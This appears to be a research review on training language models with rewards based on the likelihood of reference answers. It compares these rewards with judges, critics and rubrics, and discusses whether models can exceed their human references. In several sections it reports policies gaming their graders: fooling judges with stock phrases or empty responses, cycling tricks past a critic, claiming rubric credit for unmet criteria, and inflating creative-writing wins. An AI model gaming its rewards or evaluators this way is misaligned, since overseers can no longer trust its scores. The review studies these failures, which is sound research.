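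Training with the SymPy checker improved the model slightly faster than JEPO did when the same checker scored the answers. But the checker rejects many correct answers, so the researchers had another 70-billion-parameter Llama model judge every rejected answer again. The judge compared each answer with the reference and decided by a majority of five votes. Counting the answers it accepted raised the measured accuracies by about 25%. On this corrected measure, JEPO learned faster and finished slightly ahead, with most of its advantage on problems that the checker could not handle.

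Combining the checker's reward with JEPO worked well on both measures. The combined method used the checker's reward whenever at least one of the four attempts at a problem earned a point, and JEPO otherwise.

These results suggest that references can extend training to problems a verifier cannot check, but the effect is modest. The model trained only with the checker also improved on the uncheckable problems, so much of the skill transferred without any training signal from them. The remaining difference was measured by a judge of the same family and size as the policy. JEPO also trains the policy towards the reference's exact wording. If the judge sometimes marks a correct answer wrong because its form is unusual, it could favour a policy that writes answers the way the references do.

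### Long proofs and open-ended instructions

Even this partial check is unavailable for proofs and essays. Tang and colleagues trained on about 58,000 human-written proofs from Numina, most several sentences or paragraphs long. The baseline was supervised fine-tuning on the same proofs. They measured the probability that each trained model assigned to proofs it had not seen in training, averaged over four traces.

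At both 8 and 70 billion parameters, JEPO did better than supervised fine-tuning after the same number of passes through the data and levelled off at a better value. However, JEPO used more computation on the same data, because it generates four traces for every proof and supervised fine-tuning generates none. The researchers did not grade any proofs the models wrote, because they considered long answers too hard to assess, even for the best models of the time.

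Tang and colleagues also varied the weight on the reference term, the supervised part of the update. With a weight of 0.01 instead of about 1, the model improved much more slowly, and without the term it levelled off at a clearly worse value. On MATH, small weights had worked better. They suggest that a trace for a short problem works out the answer, whereas a trace for a proof is usually an outline, so the policy still has to learn how to turn it into a proof.

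Kwiatkowski and colleagues got a less encouraging result from a similar experiment. They used 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models and two sets of about 50,000 examples, NuminaProof and Alpaca. NuminaProof is a selection of proofs from the same source. Alpaca is a set of everyday instructions with mostly long answers, written by an OpenAI model rather than people.

They measure perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 3 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The table shows the perplexity of unseen references, with the average trace length in tokens in brackets. About five tokens per trace are formatting.

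| Model and data | Before training | Probability reward | Log-probability reward | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, proofs | 3.62 (474) | 3.62 (470) | 3.04 (9) | 3.04 |
| Qwen, proofs | 3.27 (226) | 3.27 (225) | 2.77 (5) | 2.77 |
| Llama, instructions | 3.85 (134) | 4.84 (59) | 2.56 (14) | 2.56 |
| Qwen, instructions | 4.04 (84) | 3.66 (17) | 2.44 (17) | 2.44 |

The models learned nothing about proofs from the probability reward, as expected with references this long. On instructions, its effects were erratic, and it left the Llama model worse than before. The log-probability reward improved perplexity in every case, but only to the level of supervised fine-tuning. The traces also shrank to four or five words before the answer, so training was effectively supervised fine-tuning.

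This is a serious difficulty for the whole approach, because the reason to prefer a reference-likelihood reward to supervised fine-tuning is that it trains reasoning. The reward does this very effectively on short mathematical answers, but in these experiments with long answers it removed the reasoning without hurting the models' performance.

### Why the traces shrink

Kwiatkowski and colleagues say they have no complete explanation, but they traced how the traces begin to shrink. Before training, they had each model write 1,000 traces for each of 100 questions and compared each trace's length with the log-probability of the reference. For a given question, the reference tended to be less probable after a longer trace. Training with the log-probability reward compares traces for the same question, so it favors shorter ones from the start. The probability reward doesn't have this effect,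 because its values on long references are all too close to zero.

The pattern may arise partly because the initial models are not used to writing a proof after a long trace. They assigned a reference a higher probability when it came straight after the question than when it followed one of their own traces. On short mathematical answers, the traces also shrank at first under the log-probability reward but then recovered. The Qwen model's traces on MATH averaged 381 tokens after training, compared with 222 before. Presumably the policy learned to write traces on these answers that were useful enough to justify their length.

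None of three attempts to prevent the collapse produced useful reasoning. A stronger penalty for drifting from the initial model and a penalty for traces below a minimum length both kept the traces long but made the references less probable. The third attempt was a warm start, which taught the model to produce references after its own traces before reinforcement learning began. The traces then settled at 100 to 200 tokens and perplexity stayed close to that of supervised fine-tuning, so reasoning at this length did no harm but didn't help.

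Kwiatkowski and colleagues offer two hypotheses about why it didn't. The first is that long traces may take longer to train, because it is harder to work out which of several hundred tokens contributed to the reward. They point out that this doesn't explain why only the log-probability reward shortens traces on short answers, and that it implies the length penalty should have helped. The second is that a long answer, unlike one of two or three tokens, gives the model enough room to reason internally while it processes the answer.

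A simpler reason may be that the model predicts each token of a long reference with the preceding human-written text in its context. When it predicts the fortieth line of a proof, it already has the first 39 lines, which usually help more than an outline it wrote itself. A trace can strongly affect how well the model predicts the opening and the choice of method, but these are a small share of the tokens. With a short answer, the model has only the question and the trace, so the trace matters much more.

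None of this explains why JEPO beat supervised fine-tuning on proofs. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also ran JEPO on their small models. On the Llama model with proofs, it kept traces of 34 tokens and beat supervised fine-tuning by a negligible margin, about 0.002 in log-probability per token. In the other three cases it was very slightly behind.

They suggest that the results differ because Tang and colleagues trained for about ten times as long, and this is the most likely explanation. The JEPO runs also used 64 or 128 questions per update instead of 8, and a learning rate 25 times lower, so each update was less noisy and changed the model less. If long traces hurt performance at first and help only after much more training, a short run with large updates would eliminate them before they became useful.

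This account fits the results, but nobody has tested it by running the small models for longer. Model size is another possible explanation, since the models in the JEPO study had 8 and 70 billion parameters and may have written better outlines from the start. JEPO's advantage may also not come from reasoning at all. Tang and colleagues observe that the traces change throughout training, so the policy learns each reference in varied contexts, which could reduce overfitting even if the content of the traces were useless. A control with traces from unrelated problems would help separate this effect from any benefit of reasoning, but neither study includes one.

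### Plans for the next chapter of a novel

The best evidence on long answers comes from *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, in which Gurung and Lapata (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 models to plan the next chapter of a book. They used 30 books published in or after 2024 so that the models were unlikely to have seen them. The training set had 1,004 chapters from 22 of the books, and the test set had 181 chapters from four others.

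For each chapter, the policy reads a sketch of the whole story, a summary of the plot so far, notes on the main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of what happens next. It reasons about this material and then writes a detailed plan. A copy of the initial model, which doesn't change during training, reads the plan and assigns a probability to the chapter the author wrote. The reward, called VR-CLI, depends on how much the plan lowers the perplexity of that chapter compared with having no plan.

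The improvements are small. A plan gets no reward if it lowers the chapter's perplexity by less than 0.05%, and it gets the full reward at 2%. Over a 3,000-token chapter, however, a 2% reduction raises the log-probability by about 61. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model's plans made the real chapter very slightly less probable on average.

The copy of the model that computes the probability never changes, so there is no reference term and the policy cannot raise its reward by learning the reference sentences. It can do so only by writing a plan that helps the copy predict them. This rules out the collapse into supervised fine-tuning that Kwiatkowski and colleagues observed. It also makes the evidence behind the reward a little more independent of the policy, although the copy has the same origins and presumably many of the same blind spots.

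Gurung and Lapata state that the method assumes a plan that makes the real chapter more probable will also lead to better writing. To test this, they had the unchanged model write new chapters from the plans and asked people to compare the chapters in pairs. The alternatives came from models without the training and from a model given supervised fine-tuning on the real chapters. People preferred the chapters from the trained policy's plans on almost every criterion, most clearly in science fiction and fantasy.

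The readers' preference is stronger evidence than any likelihood score, because they judged the writing and not its resemblance to the original. But the policy receives a synopsis of the real chapter, about 7% of its length, so it fills in known events rather than inventing them. Supervised fine-tuning was also a weak baseline, since it quickly overfitted on so little data. And a preference over chapters from other small models doesn't show how the writing compares with the human authors' own.

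### Likelihood as a measure of success

Both studies of proofs used the probability of references as the reward during training and measured success by the probability of unseen references. A good result shows that the policy has learned something general about human proofs rather than just memorising the training set. It also shows that the signal has coverage for long texts and that a model can learn from it. But it does not show that the model writes better proofs, because the experiments would also need to establish that the probability of references is a valid measure of quality.

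On short answers, a model can assign higher likelihood to the reference answers and still be much less accurate. On MATH, the Llama model that Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained with a verifier had a perplexity of 13.9 on the reference answers and got 42.7% of the problems right. After supervised fine-tuning, the same model had a better perplexity of 2.6 but got only 14.4% right. Without a way to check the answers, a researcher who compared perplexities would have chosen the less accurate model.

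The contrast was sharper for their Qwen model on DeepScaleR, a larger set of short-answer problems. Training with a verifier raised its accuracy from 14.0% to 38.3% but worsened its perplexity from 13.1 to 34.9. Tang and colleagues also found that, on Numina, training with a verifier improved accuracy but not the probability of the reference answers. One cause is that a verifier accepts many forms of an answer, while the reference has only one. Another is that a model can be right more often and still be very confident when it is wrong.

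Some evidence does support using likelihood. The human marks that Yu and colleagues collected are the stronger evidence, because they compare responses to the same question. Zhou and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.82 between the average probability of the reference and accuracy on MMLU-Pro over one VeriFree run, but almost any two quantities that improve during training will be correlated. Taken together, the results suggest that likelihood is a reasonable way to compare a single model's traces when the answer is short, but a poor way to compare differently trained models.

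Nobody has made the corresponding comparison for long answers, and much of their likelihood seems to have little to do with quality. In every run of the JEPO experiments on proofs, including the runs with supervised fine-tuning, the largest improvement came at the start. Tang and colleagues attribute this improvement to the models learning the right format, and they leave it out of their graphs. Learning an author's notation or the usual phrases of a textbook proof would also raise the probability of unseen proofs without making any argument sounder.

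Later research on fiction comes closer to this circularity. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2025) tested a way to save computation by replacing parts of the written trace with vectors that never become words. Across two tasks, the method kept between 69% and 96% of the improvement from ordinary reinforcement learning. One task was to say whether a story contains a plot hole, which has a correct answer, so improvement was measured by accuracy. The other was chapter planning, where improvement was measured by the likelihood of the real chapter, the same quantity that the reward uses.

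## Whether the signal reduces dependence on judges

When no program can check an answer, the usual alternative to a reference-likelihood reward is a score from a judge. The argument for preferring the likelihood has two premises:

1. Judges make mistakes that a policy can learn to exploit.
2. A reference-likelihood reward does not call a judge.

If both premises are true, training depends less on judges. Strong evidence supports the first. The second is true of the reward calculation, but judges often help choose the questions or measure the results.

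### How policies exploit judges

Every judge makes mistakes, but Gupta and Joshi found in a synthesis of 58 studies that random mistakes mostly just slow learning. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions while a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was learning mathematics. The model still reached 72.0% on a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct.

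A judge's mistakes are more dangerous when they depend on something in the response. If a judge wrongly rewards a feature, training makes responses with that feature more common, whether or not their answers are right. In a controlled experiment on arithmetic, a checker accepted any response that contained a certain word. The policy's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the word triggered acceptance only half the time, its use did not spread, because it offered too little advantage over trying to solve the problem.

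Judges also have weaknesses of this kind that nobody planted. Some accept responses that contain only a single symbol or a stock phrase that usually introduces reasoning. On average, such responses fooled Llama-3-70B 80.6% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8% and GPT-4o 14.6%. In one training run with a susceptible judge, 94.26% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another experiment, researchers trained a policy ten times against a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts, and five of the runs collapsed. In most of those five, the policy settled on empty responses within about 170 steps.

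In both experiments, the judge had a reference answer to compare each response with. Giving a judge a reference therefore doesn't prevent this kind of failure, since the judge can rate the policy's responses favourably even when they get no closer to the reference.

One group made a judge harder to fool by training it further on the strings that had fooled it. This cut the average number of false acceptances per run from 655 to 42 and prevented the collapses. But a new search still found strings that fooled the improved judges between 9% and 31% of the time. Using several judges helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In one study, a panel of nine leading models was equivalent to about two independent votes.

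A weakness in a judge does not always lead to a collapse. When researchers gave judges eight artificial biases, policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two. The first premise is therefore a claim about risk. A judge that looks accurate before training may become unreliable during it, and it is hard to predict whether it will.

### What replaces the verdict

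With a reference-likelihood reward, the policy has no judge's verdict to influence. An empty trace leaves the reference about as probable as it was without reasoning, and a stock phrase does not make a particular drug's name more likely. A trace might still raise the probability for poor reasons, for example by preparing the model for the references' usual format, but this brings little reward if the substance of the answer remains improbable.

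The reward's characteristic mistake is to give too little credit to reasoning that leads to a correct answer in different words. Gupta and Joshi describe VeriFree as trading the false acceptances of judges for the false rejections of exact matching. To compare the two, write $\rho^+$ for the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts and $\rho^-$ for the share of right answers that it rejects. With a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, right answers earn more than wrong ones on average by

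$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

On the same 500 competition problems, one model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, so $J$ was about 0.50. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, so $J$ was about 0.90. The type of error matters even when $J$ is the same. In a programming experiment with $J = 0.3$, the final policy scored 14.6 when most errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 without errors.

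Replacing a judge with the likelihood signal is probably worthwhile for short answers. It becomes less worthwhile as references get longer, because a larger share of sound answers differ from the reference.

The human marks that Yu and colleagues collected allow a direct comparison between judges and likelihood. The measure is ROC-AUC (the area under the ROC curve), which is how often a reward ranks a correct response above a wrong one, with a tie counting as half. If three of eight responses to a question are correct, there are 15 pairs of one correct and one wrong response. A reward that orders 13 of them correctly and ties on one scores 13.5 out of 15, or 0.90.

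On general questions, RLPR's mean probability scored about 0.90, compared with 0.69 for the judge and 0.61 for the rule. The three were much closer on mathematics, where the rule scored 0.95, the judge scored 0.92, and the mean probability was at least 2% better than the judge. The judge's main problems were that it failed to understand complex responses and that the software could not extract some of its verdicts.

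Part of the likelihood's lead comes from its finer-grained score. A yes-or-no checker leaves many pairs tied, and its ROC-AUC is exactly $(1 + J)/2$. The rule's 0.61 corresponds to a $J$ of 0.22, the same as for a rule that accepted no wrong answers and only 22% of the right ones. Probabilities almost never tie, so a judge that reported its confidence might close some of the gap without assessing the responses any better.

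Finer scores can also help in training. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that marked each criterion true or false with judges that rated it from 0 to 10. When the judge was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the ratings were less accurate than the true-or-false marks in all four settings tested, but they led to a better average policy in seven of eight comparisons. Ratings produced fewer ties, so the policy could learn from more of its attempts. Many of the differences were small, but they suggest that a reward's accuracy alone may not predict how well it trains a policy.

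The ROC-AUC result is also limited, more seriously, because the roughly 400 general responses came from a publicly released model that had not trained on RLPR's reward. The test therefore shows how well the likelihood ranks ordinary responses, whereas the judges that collapsed did so on unusual responses that emerged during training. Gupta and Joshi mention a reward model that withstood deliberate attacks before training but still failed when a policy was trained against it. A harder test of the likelihood would have people grade responses from late in a long RLPR run.

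### Where judgment comes back in

One objection is that the signal only shifts judgment to whoever writes and selects the references. Models often do some of this work. Before training RLPR, for example, Yu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to remove questions that were too easy. Other methods add judgment to the reward itself. Direct Reasoning Optimization combines a likelihood reward with filters and written criteria, so something still has to decide whether a response meets the criteria.

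A reference answer also depends on human judgment, but that judgment is made before training and stays fixed. A specialist who writes a reply to a patient never sees the policy's attempts, so the policy can't learn to mislead the specialist. Other people can read the reply and correct it. A reference may still be wrong, but the policy cannot make it worse, whereas a judge may become less accurate as the policy learns what the judge accepts.

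The next objection is that the policy is judging itself, because its own probabilities determine the reward. Yu and colleagues partly accept this, since they describe the probability of the reference answer as the model's own evaluation of its reasoning. In that sense the second premise is false, because the reward still depends on a model's assessment even without a separate judge.

However, the reference fixes what the policy has to predict. Rewards with no outside reference, such as the policy's confidence in its own answer, let the policy raise its score by becoming more certain of its mistakes. Gupta and Joshi review a study in which every such reward eventually led to collapse on large training sets, by about 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. A human-written reference prevents this particular failure, because confidence in a wrong answer makes the reference answer less probable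 and so lowers the reward.

The scorer can also be a separate model, like the small one in Yu and colleagues' test or the unchanging copy that scored the chapter plans. But the policy can learn to exploit a scorer that never changes. In a study of confidence rewards, the policy began to exploit a fixed scorer after about 100 steps, but did not exploit a scorer that changed with it during the 150-step run. Those rewards used no reference, so it is unclear how far the finding applies here.

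Researchers also use judges to measure the results. A judge decided which of JEPO's rejected answers on mixed mathematics were correct. Yu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to grade most of their tests and also used GPT-4.1 on the harder ones. Gupta and Joshi point out that the same method gets different scores in papers that use different graders, so some reported differences between methods may come from the grading.

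A judge used only for evaluation does much less harm than one that also provides the reward, because the policy gets no feedback from it. Keeping judges out of training may also make them more useful for evaluation. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, policies trained against reasoning judges learned to write responses that got undeservedly high scores from both those judges and the stronger judge used for evaluation. One policy won 89.6% of its comparisons on a creative writing test this way. A reference-likelihood reward gives a policy no direct incentive to learn to exploit judges.

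This reply works better for training than for oversight. People who oversee a model need to know whether its answers are good, and on open-ended tasks they can't learn that from the likelihood of a reference answer. They still need a judge or a human expert.

### A judge trained on the same references

Even if judges are risky, they might extract more information from the same references than a likelihood does. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) tested this in *Escaping the Verifier* with a method called RARO, in which one language model acts as both policy and critic. The policy reads a question, reasons and writes an answer. The critic sees that answer and the reference, unlabeled, and reasons about which one came from the expert. It can also declare a tie.

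The critic is a judge that learns from the references throughout training. It gets a reward of 1 for identifying the reference, 0 for choosing the policy's answer and, in the mathematical tasks, 0.55 for declaring a tie. It therefore does best to declare a tie unless it is more than 55% sure which answer is the reference. The policy gets 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the reference, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise. If the policy's answer to a mathematical problem is the same as the key, the critic has no basis for choosing and should declare a tie.

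In theory, RARO and the log-probability reward pursue the same goal, which is to make the references probable under the policy. The difficulty is that many traces can lead to the same answer, so the total probability of an answer is too expensive to compute. RARO's derivation avoids the calculation by learning a reward $r(x, y)$ for answers. If a policy maximises this reward, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the initial model $\pi_0$, the best it can do is

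$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Differentiating the log-probability of the references under this policy gives a simple rule for improving $r$, which is to raise it on the references and lower it on the policy's answers:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{references}}[\nabla r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[\nabla r]\Big).$$

The two terms cancel when the policy's answers have the same distribution as the references. In practice, the critic that compares answers in pairs replaces this reward, so the derivation explains the idea but does not guarantee the result.

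Cai and colleagues compared RARO with two likelihood rewards and reported the better likelihood reward for each task. In Countdown, the policy combines four numbers to make 24. DeepMath contains about 103,000 math problems. For poetry, the policy writes a poem from a short prompt, and GPT-5 decides whether it is better than the published poem the prompt was based on. The table gives accuracy for the first four rows and the share of comparisons won for the last three.

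| Task and model size | Before training | Likelihood reward | Supervised fine-tuning | RARO | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0 | 2.2 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6 | 37.7 | 35.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.4 | 43.1 | 39.0 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2 | 49.3 | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 1.5B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 7.8 | – |
| Poetry, 3B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 17.2 | – |
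| Poetry, 7B | 1.2 | 3.9 | 5.9 | 25.0 | – |

RARO outperformed the likelihood rewards in every comparison. The DeepMath results are the most convincing, because a verifier marked the answers and both methods used the same answer key. RARO's lead there grew from 3.6 points with the smallest model to 8.2 with the largest. RARO still scored 8.7 points below training with a verifier, so the critic was a useful but weaker substitute for one.

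On Countdown, the likelihood reward hardly improved the model. Cai and colleagues suggest that the initial model reasoned too poorly for its probabilities to be very informative. The task also suits this reward badly, because several expressions may equal 24 and the reference gives only one. A critic can check the arithmetic and recognize that a different expression is equally correct. The references were solutions from GPT-5, so the result is weak evidence about human-written ones.

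The poems are the only long human-written answers in the study. The 7-billion-parameter model's poem beat the published one in about 64 of 256 test cases after RARO, but in only 10 after training with a likelihood reward. This comparison is not entirely fair to the likelihood reward, for three reasons.

The most basic problem is a limit on one of the two likelihood rewards. Cai and colleagues multiplied the log-probability by 0.1 and raised anything below −1 to −1, to keep the reward from becoming extreme. Any reference with a log-probability below −10 therefore gets the same reward, whatever the trace. A 100-token poem stays above that limit only if its tokens have a typical probability of more than 0.90, which is implausibly high for a poem the model has not seen. On almost every poem, the policy could therefore learn nothing from this reward. The other reward, the geometric mean of the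 token probabilities, did not have this problem, so the experiment in effect tested only one likelihood reward on poetry.

That reward also appears to have had no reference term, since the training software treated the reward as a fixed number. JEPO did clearly worse on long proofs without that term. The experiment also did not include a likelihood gain like the one used for planning chapters.

Finally, GPT-5 judged the poems. RARO trains a policy to satisfy another language model, so if language models share biases about poetry that human readers do not, the comparison favours RARO. Cai and colleagues also kept the version of each model that did best in validation, so GPT-5 presumably had a small influence on the poetry models. A comparison by human readers, like the one for the chapters, would be better evidence.

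RARO's critic has the weakness described in the first premise. To counter it, RARO draws half of the critic's examples from a store of all the policy's past answers. When Cai and colleagues removed this store, the policy learned to cycle through tricks that the critic no longer detected. The critic's performance swung sharply after about 300 steps, and eventually it labeled everything a tie. The smallest model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.4%. Even with the store, rewards on the poetry task rose and fell during training.

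The critic is also hard for people to inspect. It writes out its reasons, but Cai and colleagues could not reduce them to a stable set of criteria, and they note that the answers it favors may differ greatly between points in training. Under a likelihood reward, the reference stays the same, so people at least know what the policy is being trained to predict.

In return, the critic can compare two of the policy's own answers when no reference exists. A likelihood reward needs the reference, so it can't help choose an answer to a new question. Cai and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter model write 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and used the critic to run a knockout tournament among them. Accuracy rose from 57.8% for a single answer to 68.4%.

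### Comparing answers with the reference

A judge has a much easier task when it only has to decide whether an answer means the same as the reference than when it has to assess the answer from scratch. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied such judges on school mathematics and on college examination questions in at least 48 subjects, including medicine and law. Experts had written the answers to the college questions. The judge was given the question, the reference and only the last step of each response, and answered yes or no.

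Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o agreed closely on these verdicts. Su and colleagues measured the agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was above 0.86 for mathematics and above 0.88 for the college subjects. The references evidently made the task clear enough for different models to reach similar verdicts. But the panel of nine judges shows that agreement does not guarantee accuracy, and two models may accept the same wrong answer.

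Su and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on 160,000 verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B and used it to train a policy of the same size. With 20,000 training questions, the policy got 30.8% of the college questions right, against 26.2% for a policy trained with a rule-based reward. With 100,000 questions, the judge-trained policy improved to 35.0%, while the rule-trained policy fell to 16.9%. However, Qwen2.5-72B also graded these tests, so any grading mistakes it shared with the judge trained on its verdicts would have counted as improvement.

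Su and colleagues did not test a likelihood reward, but a more recent method makes that comparison and tries to get some of the benefits of a judge without using one. In *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026) score the policy's actual answer by how closely it goes together with the reference. The policy writes several traces $z_1, \dots, z_M$ for a question. An answer $y$ then gets the reward

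$$\rho(y, y^\star) = \frac{\sum_{j} \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z_j)\,\pi_\theta(y^\star \mid x, z_j)}{\sum_{j} \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z_j)}.$$

The reward is an average of the reference's probability after each trace, weighted by the probability of the policy's answer after that trace. Suppose the reference is "No" and has probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 after three traces. If the answer "It isn't" has probabilities of 0.10, 0.08 and 0.01, it gets a reward of 0.68. If "Yes" has probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.80, it gets 0.14. A strict verifier would give both answers zero. The paraphrase gets a high reward without a judge because the traces that make it likely also make the reference likely.

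The reward can give partial credit to wrong answers that are close to the correct one. For one counting problem with the answer 14, Xiao and colleagues report rewards of 0.752 for 14, 0.313 for 13 and almost zero for 94. Partial credit makes sense if 13 came from a sound argument with a small slip, but 13 is still wrong. More generally, the method rewards answers that occur alongside the reference, which may include common mistakes as well as paraphrases.

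Xiao and colleagues prove that the average reward over all the policy's answers is the same as under exact matching. The credit for paraphrases and near misses is therefore offset by a lower reward for the exact answer, such as the 0.752 for 14. The training update still differs from the one under exact matching because it treats each reward as a fixed number.

Two Qwen3 models were trained on 50,000 university questions outside mathematics, and the scores are averages over six tests. The table also gives the smaller model's training time.

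| Reward | 4B model | 8B model | Hours (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 46.5 | 49.5 | 45.2 |
| Rule-based verifier | 47.6 | 51.7 | 54.7 |
| Trained judge | 47.7 | 51.8 | 57.5 |
| VeriFree | 44.9 | 48.4 | 58.7 |
| Conditional Expectation Reward | 48.7 | 52.3 | 67.4 |

The new reward did slightly better than the judge but took longer. Most of the extra time can be avoided, since with four traces per calculation instead of 16, the smaller model scored 48.0 in 55.6 hours. VeriFree did worse than the judge here but about equally well in its own paper, probably because its original data contained only very short references, while Xiao and colleagues mention no such limit for their own data.

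These results support the claim that training on short answers can work without a separate judge, though they also suggest that the plain probability reward isn't the best way to replace one. But none of the six tests involves long answers, and two of the sixteen traces that lead to a three-paragraph medical reply are unlikely to assign much probability to the same wording. The method has no obvious way to solve that problem.

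### Turning references into criteria

For long answers, a more common approach is to turn the reference into a rubric, which is a list of criteria. The specialist's reply to the patient might become two requirements, to advise against stopping the tablet suddenly and to ask about the dose. A reply in completely different words can meet both. The rubric therefore uses the substance of the specialist's advice, while a likelihood reward also counts the phrasing.

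There is some evidence that rubrics are better when their author has seen a reference answer. Gupta and Joshi report that a policy scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, after training with rubrics based on reference answers, and 32.0 after training with rubrics written without them. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) also use rubrics aligned with human experts to train models to write better.

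Rubrics that models write unaided can contain serious mistakes. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) built *ImpossibleRubrics* from questions that the supplied evidence cannot answer, so an honest response has to say so. One asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, although the evidence includes no trials of prevention. A model-written rubric gave full marks on one criterion for the answer 0.0%, as if a lack of trials meant a lack of effect. A response written to exploit the rubric scored 100 out of 100, and an honest one scored 36.

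Qin and colleagues tested rubrics from eleven models on 150 such questions. An attacking model exploited 8% to 26% of the rubrics, depending on which model had written them. The researchers also wrote rubrics from certificates, which state what an honest answer to each question may and may not claim. On 45 of the hardest questions, the attacker exploited none of the certificate-based rubrics and at least 36% of each model's rubrics.

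That contrast probably overstates the benefit, because the certificates also determined whether an answer counted as dishonest. A rubric that closely follows a certificate can hardly reward an answer that violates it. The measured rates also depended heavily on the model that checked for violations. Three versions of the check gave exploitation rates of 33.3%, 75.6% and 66.7% for the same set of rubrics and responses.

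A good rubric still needs a judge to apply it, so this approach gives up the second premise to handle long answers. In one medical experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a policy trained against a weak judge with a rubric. At first, it had not really met 39% of the criteria for which it newly gained credit, and by the end this share had risen to 65%. This trend did not appear with a strong judge. Yet when other judges compared the policy's responses with the initial model's without the rubric, they preferred the initial model's on 78.4% of the questions, so the policy had learned to meet the criteria without giving better answers.

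## Whether a model can surpass the people who wrote its references

The other claim about reference-likelihood rewards is that the policy inherits the limits of whoever wrote the references. If it does, the signal lacks reach, because it has nothing more to teach a policy that has caught up with its supervisors. In steps, the argument is:

1. The reward is highest when the policy predicts what the writers would write.
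2. A policy that predicts what the writers would write performs only as well as they do.
3. The writers' ability is therefore a ceiling on the policy's ability.

### The ceiling on exact imitation

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a formal version of this argument. Suppose $k$ writers contribute to a training set, and writer $i$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$ with probability $f_i(y \mid x)$. Chance decides which writer answers each question, and all of them are equally likely. The answers then follow the writers' mixture:

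$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x).$$

A model that has unlimited data and maximises the average log-probability of the answers ends up reproducing this mixture. Write $R(f)$ for the average quality of answers sampled from $f$. The quality of the mixture is the average of the writers' own:

$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(f_i).$$

A model that perfectly imitates the people who wrote its references is as accurate as they are on average, so it cannot beat the best of them. If three doctors answer 50%, 60% and 70% of questions correctly, the model answers 60% correctly.

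This result, Proposition 1 in the paper, depends on the assumptions that people take the model's answers exactly as it samples them and that every writer is equally likely to answer every question. If either assumption fails, a model may do better than all of its writers.

### Removing scattered mistakes

The first assumption concerns temperature, which controls how closely sampling follows the model's probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the model gives each answer as often as its probability implies. As the temperature approaches zero, the model almost always gives its most probable answer. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the most probable answers are better on average than the best writer's, answers sampled at any low enough temperature are too.

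They describe two cases in which this happens. In the simpler one, a single writer knows the right answer but sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose a question has ten possible answers, and the writer picks one at random 40% of the time. The writer is then right 64% of the time and gives each wrong answer 4% of the time. The right answer is always the most common, so a model trained on this writer can answer perfectly.

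In the other case, the writers are skilled in different areas. Suppose a heart specialist and a brain specialist both answer four-option multiple-choice questions from the two fields. Each is always right in their own field and guesses in the other, so each gets 62.5% right overall. On any question, the mixture gives the right answer a probability of 0.625 and each wrong answer 0.125, so the most probable answer is again always right.

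In both cases, a low temperature acts like a vote among the writers. Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess, where ratings measure the skill of the players and the model on the same scale. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on the written moves of human games from the website Lichess, and gave each model only games by players below a rating limit. The models received no ratings, rules or picture of the board. Each model played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish to get its own rating.

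At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them.

For the weakest group, the lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that lowering the temperature acts like a vote among players. A weak player often plays sensibly until one serious blunder, and different players blunder in different ways, so the most common move is usually not a blunder.

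Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because its players were too similar. A 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in this way. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, the players' moves became less varied as the rating limit rose. Three models provide only weak evidence, but the explanation is plausible because stronger players have already stopped making the careless mistakes that a vote removes.

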